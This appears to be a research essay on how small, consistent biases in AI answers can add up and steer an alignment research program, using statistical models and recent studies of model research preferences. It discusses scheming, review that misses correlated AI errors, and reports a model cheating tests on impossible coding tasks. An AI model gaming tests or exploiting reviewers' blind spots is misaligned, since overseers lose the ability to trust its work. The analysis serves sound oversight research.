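# How small biases in many AI answers can add up across a research program

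## The claim and the terms it needs

A research program is a long series of linked studies in which the answers to early questions determine the later ones. Researchers now ask AI systems many of these questions, such as which experiment to run, what a result means, and what to try next. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of the judgment a lead scientist exercises, lists the ability to answer much the same questions among the skills an AI needs before it can run research with little human help. A narrow answer is an AI's reply to one limited question of this kind. Each narrow answer can be defensible on its own, but if they all lean slightly the same way, enough of them can lead the program somewhere unbiased advice would not have. This concern is greatest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because AI developers expect to hand more and more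 of that research to AI.

### An example

An alignment team trying to catch a language model deceiving its users might have two methods. It can read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. It would usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell honest states from deceptive ones. Or it can test behavior by putting the model under pressure to lie and scoring what it writes.

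Researchers use both methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train ten kinds of misbehavior out of other models. They scored deception only on behavior, using public benchmarks and simulated conversations. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* calls probes "incredibly successful" at detecting deception in one test model.

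Over a year the team asks an AI 400 narrow questions. A probe works on one dataset and fails on another: is the probe weak, or are the labels bad? A week of computing time comes free: retrain the probe, or write new test scenarios? Each answer moves some working hours from one method to the other. Suppose that specialists facing the same question would differ by up to 20 hours in either direction. An answer inside that band is acceptable, because it falls within the range of competent disagreement. Suppose too that the AI's answers give behavioral tests, on average, one hour too many. (The figures are for illustration only.)

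The line from "all effort on activations" to "all effort on behavior" is an *axis*. A program has many axes, such as small models against large ones, and answers can favor one end of one axis without favoring either end of the others. *Noise* is the random spread of the answers around their own average, with standard deviation *s*. *Bias*, written *d*, is the average signed error along the axis divided by *s*. An hour too many for behavior counts as plus one and an hour too many for activations as minus one, so opposite errors cancel. If *s* is 10 hours and the average error is one hour toward behavior, *d* is 0.1. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic similarly split model errors into bias (consistent but wrong) and variance (inconsistent).

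*Drift* is the distance along the axis between where the program is and where unbiased answers would have taken it. Here it grows by an average of one hour per answer, and if nothing corrects it, it reaches 400 hours by the end of the year, or ten weeks of one person's work. Real-world evidence, such as an unexpected experimental result, can reduce drift. The *correction rate*, *k*, is the fraction of the existing drift that such evidence removes at each step. Drift doesn't measure harm, since ten misplaced weeks do little harm if both methods catch deception equally well, but may do a great deal if only a probe would have caught this particular model.

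*Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, uses "drift" differently, to mean the decay of an AI system's own alignment over many successive modifications. In the example, the research can drift while the AI stays unchanged.

Under *per-answer review*, a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer on its own merits and keeps no record of which way it leaned, so a small, consistent bias can go unnoticed. An *aggregate test* is a statistical test on the signed errors of many answers together. It needs a *reference point*, a standard for measuring the lean, such as a known result or the choices of an unbiased comparison group. If a team finds that its AI recommends behavioral tests 60% of the time, that alone does not show a bias, because behavioral tests may have been the better choice 60% of the time. A second opinion does not always help, because it may contain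 a *shared error*, one that many answers, models or reviewers have in common and that averaging over them does not remove.

### The argument in five premises

1. The AI's answers lean: along some axis, their average error is not zero.
2. The leans share a direction from one question to the next.
3. The leans accumulate, because each accepted answer moves the program and the next question starts from there.
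4. Per-answer review passes nearly every answer, since each falls within the range of competent disagreement.
5. Nothing else corrects the program as fast as the answers move it.

If all five hold, the program ends far from where unbiased advice would have taken it, even though nobody accepted a bad answer.

The claim that answers lean at all needs little support, since an average error of exactly zero would be a coincidence. A shared direction is harder to establish, because an AI might overrate behavioral tests when the question is about cost and overrate probes when the question is about coverage. Those biases would not push the program in any particular direction. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) provides some evidence of consistent preferences. It found that eight models consistently passed over the next step recommended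 in a paper in 15.0% to 36.2% of comparisons, and that several models shared some of those preferences.

A study described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives some support to the premise about review. People wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. The writers' views moved toward the slant, and warning them beforehand made no difference. Most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced." The participants were not specialists checking a research plan, so the study does little more than make the premise plausible.

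The claim depends mostly on the absence of correction. In many sciences, a biased research program eventually produces a result that contradicts its expectations. Alignment researchers have less of this protection because they cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out whether they were right. An AI could also mislead a program on purpose, but sabotage is a separate problem with its own defenses, and the five premises concern only unintended biases.

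### Handing over alignment research in stages

The main reason for giving this work to AI is speed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that AI is beginning to build itself and that safety research has to keep up. A team at OpenAI had already set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher," according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Jan Leike, who co-led that team and now works at Anthropic, still thinks that building a model that matches people at alignment research is a much easier goal than directly aligning something smarter than people.

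*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a sequence. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for each to manage the next.

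People hand over more of the work at each step. At first, agents optimize alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while humans choose the research directions and put together the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent the metrics, propose the directions and increasingly write the assessments too. The humans end up like a funding body reading reports from its grantees.

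Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the same progression in terms of how much people defer to AIs. At full deference, AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors and also make the strategic decisions. Well before that, people would defer completely on some tasks and keep control of others. The author hopes for a "basin" in which AIs that start out good enough make later AIs more aligned and wiser, and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. Such a basin could provide the correction that the five-premise argument assumes is missing, but only for errors the AIs can recognize. They may not recognize a bias that every generation inherits from similar training data.

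*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* proposes treating an AI as ready, and deferring to it, once its process yields better conclusions than humans would otherwise reach. Developers could check this by withholding training data from after 2020 and seeing whether the agents discover the key results of later years, which would at least test where a line of research ends up. No such check is standard, and the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for readiness. Drift is a failure to evaluate research correctly, which Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* names as one of three ways the effort could fail, along with scheming and a shortage of time and resources. Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

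AI systems already do some of the research work at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

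In alignment research itself, Chen and colleagues gave agents more freedom. Five agents at a time searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and read one another's scores, for up to 48 hours per type of misbehavior. The best AI method beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which humans had submitted ideas, although the humans could not revise theirs. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But a benchmark scored every attempt, so poor directions got low scores, and Chen and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to research without such a score.

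AI can steer a research program without planning it, so OpenAI's low figure for planning offers little reassurance. In the running example, the AI never plans. It helps to interpret a probe's failure and suggests what to do with a free week, and the division of effort follows from 400 such replies. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar observation about red teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures. Even when the assignment looks mechanical, an agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what happened and how to present it.

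### Errors that reviewers do not see

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that a safety assessment could look compelling but be wrong by accident. Following Leike, they divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can check the answer. The problem is with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until experiment and a new theory forced them to give it up.

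Alignment research involves many such tasks because researchers can't directly study the systems they ultimately care about. They study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, probes and models with deliberately planted flaws, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about a more capable system in the world. They also have to combine many findings into one probability.

Each of these jobs can fail in its own way. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong and review does not catch it. Agents trained on human judgments also learn the flaws in those judgments. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is sound, within its stated uncertainty, but the mistake is in how they are combined. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Read as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten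 rest on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them, so the true risk is much higher than the independent reading suggests.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's would be harder to spot. The most important for drift is optimization pressure. Training rewards research that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones judges miss. Second, agents may make alien mistakes, which a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Third, agents' mistakes are correlated because they share weights, training processes and data to a degree that human colleagues do not. Fourth, the volume of work makes these correlations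 harder to trace and gives reviewers less time. Fifth, humans may be unable to follow some future arguments.

The argument is conceptual, and its evidence from current models is indirect. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Because these attempts were caught, they show that agents produce bad work under pressure, but not how much bad work goes undetected.

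They see two ways to train agents to perform these tasks reliably, and find open problems in both. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need to be able to judge the hard task to confirm that it had. Or they could break the hard task into parts that people can check, but existing schemes have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated.

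### From hidden errors to drift

In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues name steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions as another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. It involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. They do not develop the point, give the errors an axis or a sign, or ask how far a program moves after a given number of answers. The five-premise argument goes beyond theirs in these respects.

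In their ten-paper case, all the papers exist but somebody counts them wrongly. In the running example, some of the studies on activations never happen, so a reader who weighed every published paper correctly and allowed for every correlation would still see too few probes. The correlated errors they describe are a likely cause. Even if nobody knows in advance which way a given model leans, a team that puts all 400 questions to that model gets the same lean in every answer.

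They come closest to a dynamic account when they remark that, once agents design the measures that later agents optimize, a flaw in one measure spreads through all the research that relies on it. A repeated preference is enough to cause drift, even if no measure is flawed.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the authors' summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong, raises an objection that applies here too. The commenter argues that people will know AI research contains errors and will trust it less, so the main harm would be weak evidence and slow progress, with little false confidence. This seems largely right for beliefs. If a team gives an AI's reading of a result half the usual weight, the bias in the team's beliefs shrinks accordingly. Discounting the AI's advice helps less when the team is choosing an experiment. The free week on the computing cluster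 can go either to the probe or to new test scenarios, and if the team follows the AI's suggestion, it commits the whole week even if it doubts the suggestion.

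## How small biases add up when answers do not affect each other

The simplest model of drift treats every answer as a push along the axis and adds up the pushes. It assumes that no answer affects the next and that no experimental result corrects the program's direction. Even so, it shows how an error too small to notice in one answer can determine where a program ends up.

### Why bias outgrows noise

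The average error per answer is *d* × *s*, so over *n* answers the bias adds up to *n* × *d* × *s*. The random parts of the errors partly cancel, because some are positive and some are negative. If they are independent, their variances add (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so their sum has a variance of *n* × *s*² and a standard deviation of *s* × √*n*.

Bias therefore grows with *n* and noise only with √*n*. The two are equal when *n* = 1/*d*², which is (*s*/*b*)² if *b* is the bias in hours. That is 100 answers when *d* is 0.1, 400 when it is 0.05, and 10,000 when it is 0.01.

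In the running example, *s* is 10 hours and the average error is one hour toward behavioral tests. The last column below assumes that the total follows a bell curve.

| Answers | Total from bias (hours) | Standard deviation from noise (hours) | Chance that the errors sum toward behavioral tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 98% |
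| 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 | over 99.99% |

Even with an unbiased adviser, noise in 400 answers would typically leave the program about 200 hours from the ideal, in either direction. The bias adds 400 hours, always in the same direction.

Dividing the work into narrow questions reduces the total noise but not the total bias. Suppose the team had instead asked for four quarterly plans, each with an average error of 100 hours and noise of 1,000 hours, so that *d* is still 0.1. Over the year, the bias would again total 400 hours, but the noise would total 2,000. The plans would then lean toward activations overall about 42% of the time, compared with about 2% for the 400 narrow answers.

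How often a team asks questions also matters. A team that consults a human expert twice a week needs about a year to collect 100 answers, while one that asks an AI 25 questions a day needs four days.

### A small effect over a long season

A bias of this size is very hard to detect in a single answer. In an equal mix of answers from the biased AI and an unbiased adviser, the difference between the two would account for about 0.25% of the variance in the errors, which many researchers would dismiss as too small to matter.

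Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, found a similar number in baseball. He calculated that differences in skill between major-league players explain about a third of 1% of the variance in a single turn at bat (hit or no hit), based on batting averages that cluster around .270 with a standard deviation of about .025. When he asked psychology students and faculty at Yale who understood the statistics to estimate this percentage, their median guess was 25%. Even between a .320 hitter and a .220 hitter, skill accounts for only 1.3% of the variance in a single turn.

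Skill matters in baseball because its effects build up. By Abelson's figures, differences in skill overtake chance after about 314 turns at bat, by the same 1/*d*² rule, and account for roughly 60% of the variance in hits over 500 turns. Abelson suggests that tiny effects may also accumulate when like-minded policy makers make repeated decisions, and an AI that answers one team's questions all year is a similar case. He adds that a small effect stays small if nothing accumulates. If a team asks an AI a single question and builds nothing on the answer, the bias matters no more than its quarter of 1% suggests.

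James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, objected in an unpublished 1986 draft that the guesses may have depended on how Abelson worded the question, and that a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict anyway. His objection weakens the survey as evidence about intuition but doesn't affect the arithmetic of a season. The Yale psychologists probably overrated one turn at bat because they had whole seasons in mind. Someone reviewing AI answers can easily make the opposite mistake by judging a year of answers from a single one.

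### Choices between two options

Many narrow answers are choices, such as whether to retrain the probe or write new test scenarios. Suppose that when the two options are equally good, the AI picks the behavioral one 55% of the time. If a behavioral pick scores +1 and the other scores −1, the average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is just under 1, so this bias is another case of *d* = 0.1.

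The chance that the favored side wins a majority follows from a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that Condorcet considered voters who err independently and who each have the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is practically certain to be right.

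The proof also works for a coin weighted toward behavioral tests. If each choice has a 55 percent chance of favoring behavioral tests, the probability that most of the choices favor them is about 0.84 for 101 choices and above 0.999 for 1,001. The lean can vary from question to question, and some choices can even lean the other way, because later versions of the theorem require only that voters be better than chance on average.

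The bias has a smaller effect than these probabilities may suggest if the team simply runs each experiment the AI picks. Over 1,001 choices, the team would run about 551 behavioral experiments and 450 on activations, instead of about 500 of each. The excess stays at five percentage points however long the program runs. But if someone uses the tally to make one decision, for example by counting which method came out ahead more often and dropping the other, a five-point lean over that many choices makes the result nearly certain.

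However, a small lean is likely to change which option gets the majority only when the options are closely matched. If probes were the better choice in 60% of cases, a five-point lean against them would reduce their share to 55%, and they would still very probably be chosen in most cases.

### Readings of results

An AI's errors in interpreting results also multiply together. A Bayes factor measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. If a team starts at even odds that behavioral tests catch more deception than probes do, a result with a Bayes factor of 3 moves the odds to 3 to 1.

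Suppose the AI reads that factor as 3.3. Few reviewers would object to a 10% difference in such a rough judgment. But suppose the team collects 50 results that together favor neither side, so that the true factors multiply to 1 and the odds should stay even. If the AI overstates every factor by 10%, the errors multiply to 1.1^50, and the odds become about 117 to 1. The team would then be more than 99% confident in something its evidence doesn't support. After 100 such results, the odds would be about 13,800 to 1.

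Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the additive model applies here too. Each reading adds a bias of about 0.095, the natural logarithm of 1.1. If the readings also scatter at random by about 30% in either direction, *d* is 0.36, and the total bias exceeds the typical total noise after about eight results. After 50, the noise typically multiplies or divides the odds by about six, so the team's odds would usually end up between 18 to 1 and 750 to 1.

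Strong evidence can survive biased readings. If the 50 results really favored probes by 10,000 to 1, the biased readings would still favor them by about 85 to 1. The danger is greatest when a conclusion depends on many weak results. Bowkis and colleagues draw a similar contrast for safety assessments, which range from cases where a single experiment settles the question to cases where the answer depends on all the evidence combined. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but then people have to trust its judgment of which papers matter, and that judgment can also be biased.

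Multiplying Bayes factors also assumes that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result does not help predict the next. The ten papers in the example from Bowkis and colleagues violate this assumption because they share one theory. If the AI is also biased, the team both overcounts its evidence and misreads it.

### How engineers add up small errors

Engineers face the same problem when they build something from parts that are all slightly off size. Each part has a tolerance, *T*, the largest deviation from its intended size that an inspector will accept. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, compares ways of predicting how far the whole assembly can be from its intended size. In the simplest case, *n* parts with the same tolerance lie end to end.

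The worst-case method assumes that every part deviates in the same direction by as much as its tolerance allows, for a total of *n* × *T*. If the assembly can absorb that much, it is certain to fit, but making the parts precise enough may be expensive. The root-sum-square method takes the square root of the sum of the squared tolerances, which gives *T* × √*n*. It allows much looser parts, provided the deviations are independent and center on the intended size.

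The second condition often fails. Scholz reports that the statistical method has generally worked less well in practice than its users hoped, and that it is hard to center a manufacturing process exactly on its target. *Variation in Assemblies* (Whitney 2004), a set of MIT course notes, describes one way this happens. A machinist removing metal stops as soon as the part is small enough to pass inspection, so the parts collect at the large end of the accepted range and their errors are in the same direction.

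Scholz gives a formula, building on earlier engineers' work, for the case in which each part's average may be off by up to a fraction *h* of its tolerance. The total is then *n* × *T* × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/√*n*). As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks and the first does not, so with any allowance for a shift the total ends up growing with *n*. The running example supplies some numbers, with the 20-hour band of competent disagreement as the tolerance and a shift of one hour, a twentieth of it. For 400 answers:

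- the worst-case method gives 8,000 hours;
- root-sum-square gives 400 hours;
- the formula with the shift gives 780 hours, of which 400 come from the shift.

Some engineers have dealt with shifts by multiplying the root-sum-square figure by a fixed safety factor, such as 1.5. For 100 answers, this gives 300 hours, which is enough to cover the formula's 290. For 400 answers, it gives 600 hours, which is too little because the formula gives 780. If a research team allowed a fixed margin for its AI's errors, that margin would also become too small as the number of answers grew.

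The two methods also need different inspections. The worst-case method needs only a gauge that accepts or rejects each part. The statistical method needs measurements of at least a sample of parts, because the inspector has to know their average size. Per-answer review is like the gauge. It can guarantee the 8,000-hour limit, but the 400-hour figure depends on the average error across answers, which this review doesn't record.

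Some parts can also count more than others, and Scholz notes that the usual statistical approximation fails if a few of them dominate the total. In a research program, for example, ten answers might each redirect hundreds of hours while the rest redirect one hour each. The program would then behave more like one with ten answers, in which noise outweighs a small bias. Reviewers could also check those ten answers much more closely than they could check 400.

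### Errors that answers have in common

Independence can fail even when no answer influences another. Scholz mentions heat, which makes different parts expand together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops one vote from affecting the next, but voters who have all seen the same misleading evidence still tend to err together. Similarly, an AI in four hundred separate conversations doesn't remember its earlier replies, but its training is the same each time, and the team probably frames its questions in much the same way.

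Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two answers, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The variance of the sum is the *n* separate variances plus a covariance of *r* × *s*² for each of the *n* × (*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the sum = *n* × *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 400 answers and an *r* of 0.05, the last bracket is 20.95, so the standard deviation of the sum rises from 200 hours to about 915. The effective sample size is 400 divided by 20.95, or about 19, so an average over the 400 answers is only as precise as an average over about 19 independent ones. Adding more answers hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 here. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits the formula for effective sample size to Kish (1965) and adds that, for raw errors, it holds exactly only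 if all the errors have the same variance.

One way to picture the correlation is to split each random error into an individual part, which changes with every answer, and a common part, which stays the same throughout the program. It is as if the team drew the common part once, when it chose its AI and its way of asking. The common part has a standard deviation of *s* × √*r*, or about 2.2 hours. If the team draws plus 2.2, this adds to the AI's usual one hour, and the program drifts by 3.2 hours per answer and ends up about 1,300 hours toward behavioral tests. If the team draws minus 2.2, the program ends up about 500 hours toward activations.

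A team cannot tell from its own program alone whether an error shared by all its answers is peculiar to that program or a bias typical of AIs like the one it uses. Suppose the team somehow learns that its answers lean by 3.2 hours on average. One hour might be typical of such AIs and the rest peculiar to the program, or all 3.2 hours might be typical. Both parts enter every answer in the same way, so collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of their sum. Separating them would require comparing several programs that use different AIs or ask in different ways. The team has little reason to care about the split, since its program drifts by the sum.

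Even a faint correlation can therefore shift the overall result as much as a bias. An *r* of 0.01 produces a common part with a typical size of 0.1 × *s*, as large as the bias in the running example, but nobody can predict its direction. With an *r* of 0.05, the chance that 400 answers lean toward behavioral tests overall falls from 98% to about 67%, and adding more answers, however many, barely raises it. The drift is usually larger than before, but harder to predict. Similarly, in one version of Condorcet's theorem, even an enormous jury is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

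Direct measurements of *r* exist for a related case, in which several AIs judge the same items:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.
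- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 0.53 between judges from one model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6.

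These figures describe how often different AIs err together on one question. Drift depends on how one AI's errors on different questions relate, so the figures can't be used directly in the drift formula. They do matter when a team wants second opinions. Sending each question to three leading models and averaging the replies removes much less error than the team might expect. Adding weaker models may help a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but a majority vote of just the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate.

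A single average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues note that papers can be dependent as a group even if no two of them are, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it could not do so would fail at once.

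### When biases cancel

Scholz's total for shifted parts reaches its maximum only if all the shifts have the same sign. Research answers may well lean in different directions on different kinds of question. If the AI leans one hour toward behavioral tests on 60% of questions and one hour toward activations on the other 40%, the net bias is a fifth of an hour per answer. The drift over 400 answers then falls to 80 hours, and the bias exceeds the noise only after about 2,500 answers. If the questions fall into 20 equally common kinds and a coin toss sets the direction for each kind, the typical drift over 400 answers is about 90 hours.

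For this reason, an AI that is consistently wrong does not necessarily cause drift. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates bias from variance by giving a fixed model the same task repeatedly while varying the examples in the prompt and the random sampling. An AI could show a strong bias on every task by that measure and still have a *d* near zero if its errors on different tasks pointed in opposite directions.

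Biases on different axes don't cancel, but they produce less total drift than the same biases on one axis. Suppose the 400 answers are split evenly among 16 unrelated axes, and each answer leans one hour in the same direction on its axis. The program then drifts 25 hours on every axis, less than the 50 hours of noise there. If hours on all the axes count equally, the total distance, by Pythagoras's theorem, is 100 hours, compared with 400 if every answer leaned the same way on one axis. An axis that hundreds of a team's questions touch, such as the choice between activations and behavior in the running example, is therefore a bigger concern.

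A bias can also change direction over time. If the AI favors behavioral tests for 200 answers and then favors activations equally strongly for another 200, the expected drift in the additive model returns to zero by the end of the year. That figure may understate the harm, because the team spent the first half of the year on the wrong experiments and cannot recover that time.

Replacing the AI can have a similar effect. Scholz describes manufacturers who recenter a process when it is off center. The new setting is usually slightly off too, so repeated corrections turn a steady shift into ordinary variation. If a team used four AIs in turn during the year, and the error common to each AI's answers were independent of the others', that error would typically add up to about 450 hours of drift instead of 890. The one-hour bias present in all four AIs would still add up to 400 hours.

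## Which way AI research answers lean, and by how much

In the additive model, answers cause drift only if they err in the same direction from one question to the next. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on whether AI research answers do this. They report many leans, but none gives a value of *d* for a choice between two lines of research. Calculating *d* would require an axis with two named ends, a reference point, and the spread of the answers around their average.

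Estimates of bias depend on what the AI's answers are compared with. Some researchers compare AI choices with human choices, but the difference measures the AI's bias only if the humans were unbiased. Others compare AI predictions with experimental results. These comparisons can yield a *d*, but only for questions that an experiment can settle.

### Choosing the next step

Trehan and Chopra asked eight models which of two directions a research project should pursue next, given what it has found so far. They collected 41 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated end of the models' training data, and 19 of them yielded usable questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted each paper's goal, hypotheses, results and suggestions for future work. Each of the 80 questions paired one of those suggestions with a plausible one from a similar paper. Every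 model answered every question twice, with the order of the options reversed, because models often favor an option for its position.

A model diverged stably if it passed over the authors' suggestion in both orders. The rate ran from 15.0% of pairs for Gemini 3 Pro to 36.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The models chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and their choice changed with the order in the remaining 12.5% to 28.7%. Choosing by coin toss would produce stable divergence in 25% of pairs, so the divergence rate alone is weak evidence of a preference. But coin-toss choices would differ between the two orders half the time, far more often than any model's did. The models therefore have real preferences, and these match the authors' more often than not.

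The models often diverged from the authors on the same pairs. If each model had diverged independently at its own rate, about 73 of the 80 pairs would have had at least one stable divergence. Only 45 did, and in 24 of those at least four models diverged. On average, two models shared a stable divergence on 15.6% of pairs, compared with about 7% expected by chance. A common bias would produce this overlap, but so would questions where the alternative was sometimes better or where the extracted summary left out the authors' reasons.

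Trehan and Chopra changed the prompts for the 169 stable divergences. Dropping the assistant role, dropping the research goal or rewording the question left between 67% and 81% of them in place. Most of the others became dependent on order, and few switched to the authors' suggestion. When seven of the models were asked to predict what the authors would choose, 73% of the divergences remained, so in most cases the models were not overriding a choice they could correctly predict.

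GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were more likely to make that distinction, and switched to the authors' suggestion in 21% and 14% of their cases. One case involved a scientific assistant that picked the right sub-agent 90% of the time. Asked for its own choice, Opus 4.5 calculated that ten such steps would all succeed only 35% of the time, and chose to work on long tasks first. Asked to predict the authors' choice, it cited the weakest component in their results and picked their suggestion. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted either argument.

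To look for a direction, Trehan and Chopra sorted the options in the divergent pairs into five kinds of work. In 41 of the 169 divergences, both options were of the same kind. Their counts for the other 128 give these totals:

| Kind of work | Moves toward it | Moves away from it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling and generalization (testing a method at other sizes or in other settings) | 47 | 9 | +38 |
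| Mechanisms, interpretability and theory | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Changes to the method | 35 | 51 | −16 |
| Applications | 1 | 17 | −16 |
| Datasets, benchmarks and tools | 29 | 49 | −20 |

In the running example, probing activations would probably belong in the second row and building test scenarios in the last. If the table is taken at face value, these models would push the team toward probing activations, the opposite of the lean the example assumes.

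But these totals alone don't show how far the models lean, because they cover only divergences and don't adjust for which options were available. If authors seldom recommend scaling work and the alternatives often include it, a model that errs at random will move toward scaling more often than away from it, because it has more chances to. If we score each of the 640 choices (eight models on 80 pairs) as plus one for a stable move toward scaling, minus one for a stable move away, and zero otherwise, the average is about 0.2 standard deviations. That is twice the *d* in the running example, but the imbalance in available options could account for some or all of it. The 169 divergences also come from only 45 pairs. The 12 moves from applications to scaling, for instance, could come from as few as two pairs.

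Trehan and Chopra put some of the same questions to people in a small pilot. Ten participants, with a median of three years' experience in machine learning, gave 108 responses on 23 of the pairs. They abstained 13 times and chose the authors' suggestion in 61% of the rest. The eight models chose it about 64% of the time across all 80 pairs, counting each order separately. Trehan and Chopra warn against direct comparison because each participant saw a pair in only one order and the 23 pairs were a filtered subset. Still, the pilot gives no reason to think that the models depart from the authors' suggestions more often than other people do. To assess drift, we would also need to know whether people depart from those suggestions in the same direction as the models, but Trehan and Chopra did not sort the participants' choices by kind of work.

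Claude Sonnet 4.5 also extracted the material, reworded it and helped filter the alternatives, so its preferences may have shaped the questions. An author's list of future work is only a rough guide to what a project should do next, because authors may list what a reviewer would like to see or work they don't intend to do themselves.

### Proposals compared with later papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals were about 26% as similar to these papers as the papers were to one another. In their ideas, the proposals were 18% as similar.

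The models were better at finding the problems researchers work on than the solutions they propose. In machine learning systems research, Llama 4 Scout, when assigned a topic, matched 10% of the human papers on the problem but under 1% on the approach. Part of this drop is natural because approaches are more specific than problems. The human papers themselves matched one another on 28% of problems but 4% of approaches. The two older models, whose training ended before 2026, matched more of the human ideas than the four newer ones, which might have seen the 2026 papers.

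A low match shows that the proposals differ from the human papers but not in which direction, since proposals scattered evenly around the human papers would also score low. But the proposals were clustered. Zhong and colleagues also scored how varied each set of ideas was, and when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose its own topics in machine learning systems, its proposals scored 17% for variety, compared with 85% for the human papers. In a comparison of equal numbers of documents on automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 distinct tasks and the human papers covered 200. If proposals cluster this tightly, their average is likely to differ from the human average in some respect. Assigning topics to the agents raised the number of tasks to 125, so a team can reduce the clustering by spreading out its questions.

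Two examples from a comparison of human papers and AI proposals suggest that answers could be scored on whether they change a trained network or add components around it. In both, the human paper changed the network, while the AI proposal for the same problem added components. One problem was the time it takes to load "experts," the sections of a large network that the model uses only when it needs them. The human researchers retrained the network to reuse recently loaded experts, while the AI proposed software to predict which ones it would need next. However, other AI proposals in the comparison matched the human approach, and two hand-picked cases can't establish a lean.

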